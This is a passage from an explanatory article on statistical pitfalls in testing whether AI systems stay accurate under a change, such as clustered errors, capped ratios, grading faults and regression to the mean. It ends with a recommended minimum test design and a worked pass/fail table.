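where d_{c,i} is the change in score on question i of group c and d̄ is the average change. If the changes within a group tend to go the same way, they add up before squaring and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. Several rewordings of one question also form a group, so 100 questions in 24 versions do not count as 2,400 independent questions.

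Running each question several times reduces another source of error, the variation in a system's answers to the same question. With K runs per question, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n,

where x is the system's true success rate on a question and σ² the variance of its results on that question. Only the second term shrinks as K grows. In Miller's example, where true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs cut the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. After that, only more questions help. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since this changes the system's behaviour and can make differences between questions larger.

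A single run at temperature zero isn't enough to show that performance is stable. Kübler and colleagues explain that rounding errors can change a model's answers when only the hardware or the batch of requests changes. They cite work in which such changes moved reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%. Evaluators should therefore run the original condition twice to see how many results change between identical tests.

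They also need to keep the result for each question, labeled so that it can be matched across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within five points based on three run averages, but could not include a paired test because the individual results were not linked. Three averages give a poor estimate of how much runs vary, so they are weak evidence of equivalence.

### Ratios near the floor

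Systems B and C both have a chance-corrected ratio of 0.67, but the figure is informative only for B. B's 95% interval is about 0.60 to 0.74. C's ratio is 2 points above chance divided by 3 points above chance, and both figures have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The true denominator could easily be zero or negative, so the ratio could take almost any value. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, excludes no value for C.

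Many evaluators, including Rabanser and colleagues and Iovine and colleagues, cap ratios at 1. The cap can turn a noisy result into a perfect score. If C had happened to get 30% after the change, its ratio would have been 1.67, a clear sign of noise, but the cap would have reduced it to 1.00.

Capping the retention ratio at 1 also makes stable systems look slightly worse than they are. If a system has a true accuracy of 60% in both conditions and is tested on 200 separate questions in each, its ratio will vary around 1 by about 0.08. The cap lowers values above 1 to 1 but leaves those below unchanged, so the average comes out at about 0.97, or about 0.94 with 50 questions per condition. Evaluators should therefore average the uncapped ratios and calculate intervals from them, or use the drop in percentage points, which has no denominator.

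### Choices that create false stability

Adding more questions will not help if the test cannot show a failure. The change may be too mild to affect any system, such as replacing "big" with "large" in every question. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* uses the term "assay sensitivity" for the ability to detect a real difference, and treats a lack of it as a separate problem from a small sample.

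A test that is too easy or too hard has the same weakness. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scores models by their "fidelity deviation", so a high score is bad. It used 62 questions to test whether the eight models with the highest scores were equivalent within five points. A finding of equivalence could show that these models did about equally badly on those questions, but easier questions might still separate them. *NOLLI* avoided this problem by leaving models at the floor out of its equivalence claim.

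A system's overall score can stay the same while its performance gets worse for some users. Say a test has 300 questions in English and 100 in Polish. If accuracy rises from 80% to 84% in English and falls from 60% to 48% in Polish, the system gets 300 of 400 right both times. Evaluators should make each group large enough to test and choose the groups beforehand, because if they check 20 groups at the 5% level, on average one will show a significant change by chance even if performance hasn't changed.

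Subbaswamy and colleagues search automatically for the worst-affected group. They used data from one hospital to estimate how the accuracy of a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would fall if doctors ordered a certain lab test more often. Their estimate roughly matched the model's accuracy at another hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients instead of 11%. Smaller groups require more data to estimate accuracy, so strong shifts are the hardest to assess.

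Errors in the answer key usually make a measured drop in accuracy smaller than the real one. If the key gives a random wrong option for 10% of four-option questions, a fall from 90% to 60% appears as a fall from 81% to 55%. Repairing the key, as researchers did for τ-bench's airline tasks, therefore makes both the score and any change in it more accurate.

Faults in the grading software can distort results more. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting answers raised a model's measured accuracy from 23% to 57% with no change in its output. The stricter rule had rejected answers with a dollar sign in front of the number. If that rule missed the same share of right answers in both conditions, a real drop of 15 points would show up as a drop of only six.

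Leaked questions have a similar effect. If a system has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions and still recognises those questions after the change, it gets them right both times. A fall from 70% to 50% on the other questions then appears as a fall from 82% to 70% overall.

Dropping failed runs can completely hide a decline in performance. For example, an agent might complete 50 of 100 tasks before a change. Afterwards, 30 runs crash and it completes 35 of the other 70. Excluding the crashes leaves its success rate at 50%, although it completed only 35% of its tasks. If a fault in the test equipment caused the crashes, the evaluator should repeat those runs, along with any that crashed in a similar way before the change. Software can also drop results without anyone noticing. Singh found that two faults had non-randomly removed comparisons from his collection, and fixing them made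 the usable set 44% larger.

### Choices that create false decline

Evaluators often keep only the questions a system got right, then change them and test it again. Some of those right answers were luck, so accuracy can fall on the second test even if the changes have no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a system always gets 200 of 400 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the others. It gets about 300 right on the first run. If the evaluator asks those 300 again without changing anything, the system will get about 250 right, and its accuracy on them will drop from 100% to about 83%.

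The remedy is to select the questions using one run, then run them again unchanged to get the baseline. Here the baseline would be 83%, and only a fall below that would count as an effect of the change. If the questions were instead chosen because the system got them wrong, its score would tend to rise on the second run even though the questions were the same.

Choosing among systems has the same effect. If ten equally good systems, each with a true accuracy of 60%, take a 200-question test, the best of them will score about 65% on average. If the evaluator then tests that system in a new condition, its accuracy will probably appear to fall by about five points.

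### A minimum design

An evaluator can guard against most of these errors by planning the test in advance.

- Fix the required level of performance, the margin, the number of questions and the rules for repeating failed runs before testing.
- Use the same questions, or checked matching versions, in every condition, and run the original condition twice.
- Apply the change at several strengths, from barely noticeable to severe.
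- Test a known-good system that should cope with the change, and a known-bad one that should not.

If the known-good system fails, the changed questions may be unanswerable or the answer key may be wrong. If the known-bad system passes, the change is too mild or the scoring is too crude. The known-bad system should do well in the original condition, as System H did with its memorised answers, so that its score has room to fall. Adding the constant-answer program helps check whether the pass mark excludes a system that does nothing.

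*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes such a check, with 635 paired items and a five-point margin. It found one set-up equivalent to GPT-5.2 but did not find GPT-4.1 equivalent, as GPT-4.1 would have needed a 12-point margin to pass. The choice of margin also affects the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, a deliberately different version of the model failed with a margin of 0.03 but would have passed with 0.05, the widest margin the paper reports.

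If about 20% of results change between conditions and only a drop matters, a five-point margin requires about 500 questions at each strength. If the evaluator expects a real but tolerable drop of two points, the number rises to about 1,400. Publishing the result for every question, as Singh recommends, lets others check the calculation.

For the earlier systems, the user needed at least 80% accuracy and could accept a drop of up to ten points. To pass after allowing for sampling error, a system must have a lower limit for accuracy above 80% and an upper limit for the drop below ten points. These are one-sided 95% confidence limits, assuming 400 separate questions per condition.

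| Entrant | Accuracy after the change (lower limit) | Drop in points (upper limit) | Level | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 84% (81.0%) | 6 (9.9) | Pass | Pass |
| System B | 70% (66.2%) | 22 (26.4) | Fail | Fail |
| System C | 27% (23.3%) | 1 (6.2) | Fail | Pass |
| Constant answer | 25% (21.4%) | 0 (5.0) | Fail | Pass |

A passes, but one more wrong answer after the change would have pushed its upper limit above ten points. An evaluator who expects a result this close should plan a larger test from the start. Adding questions after a near miss and stopping at the first pass would make a system with too large a drop more likely to pass.
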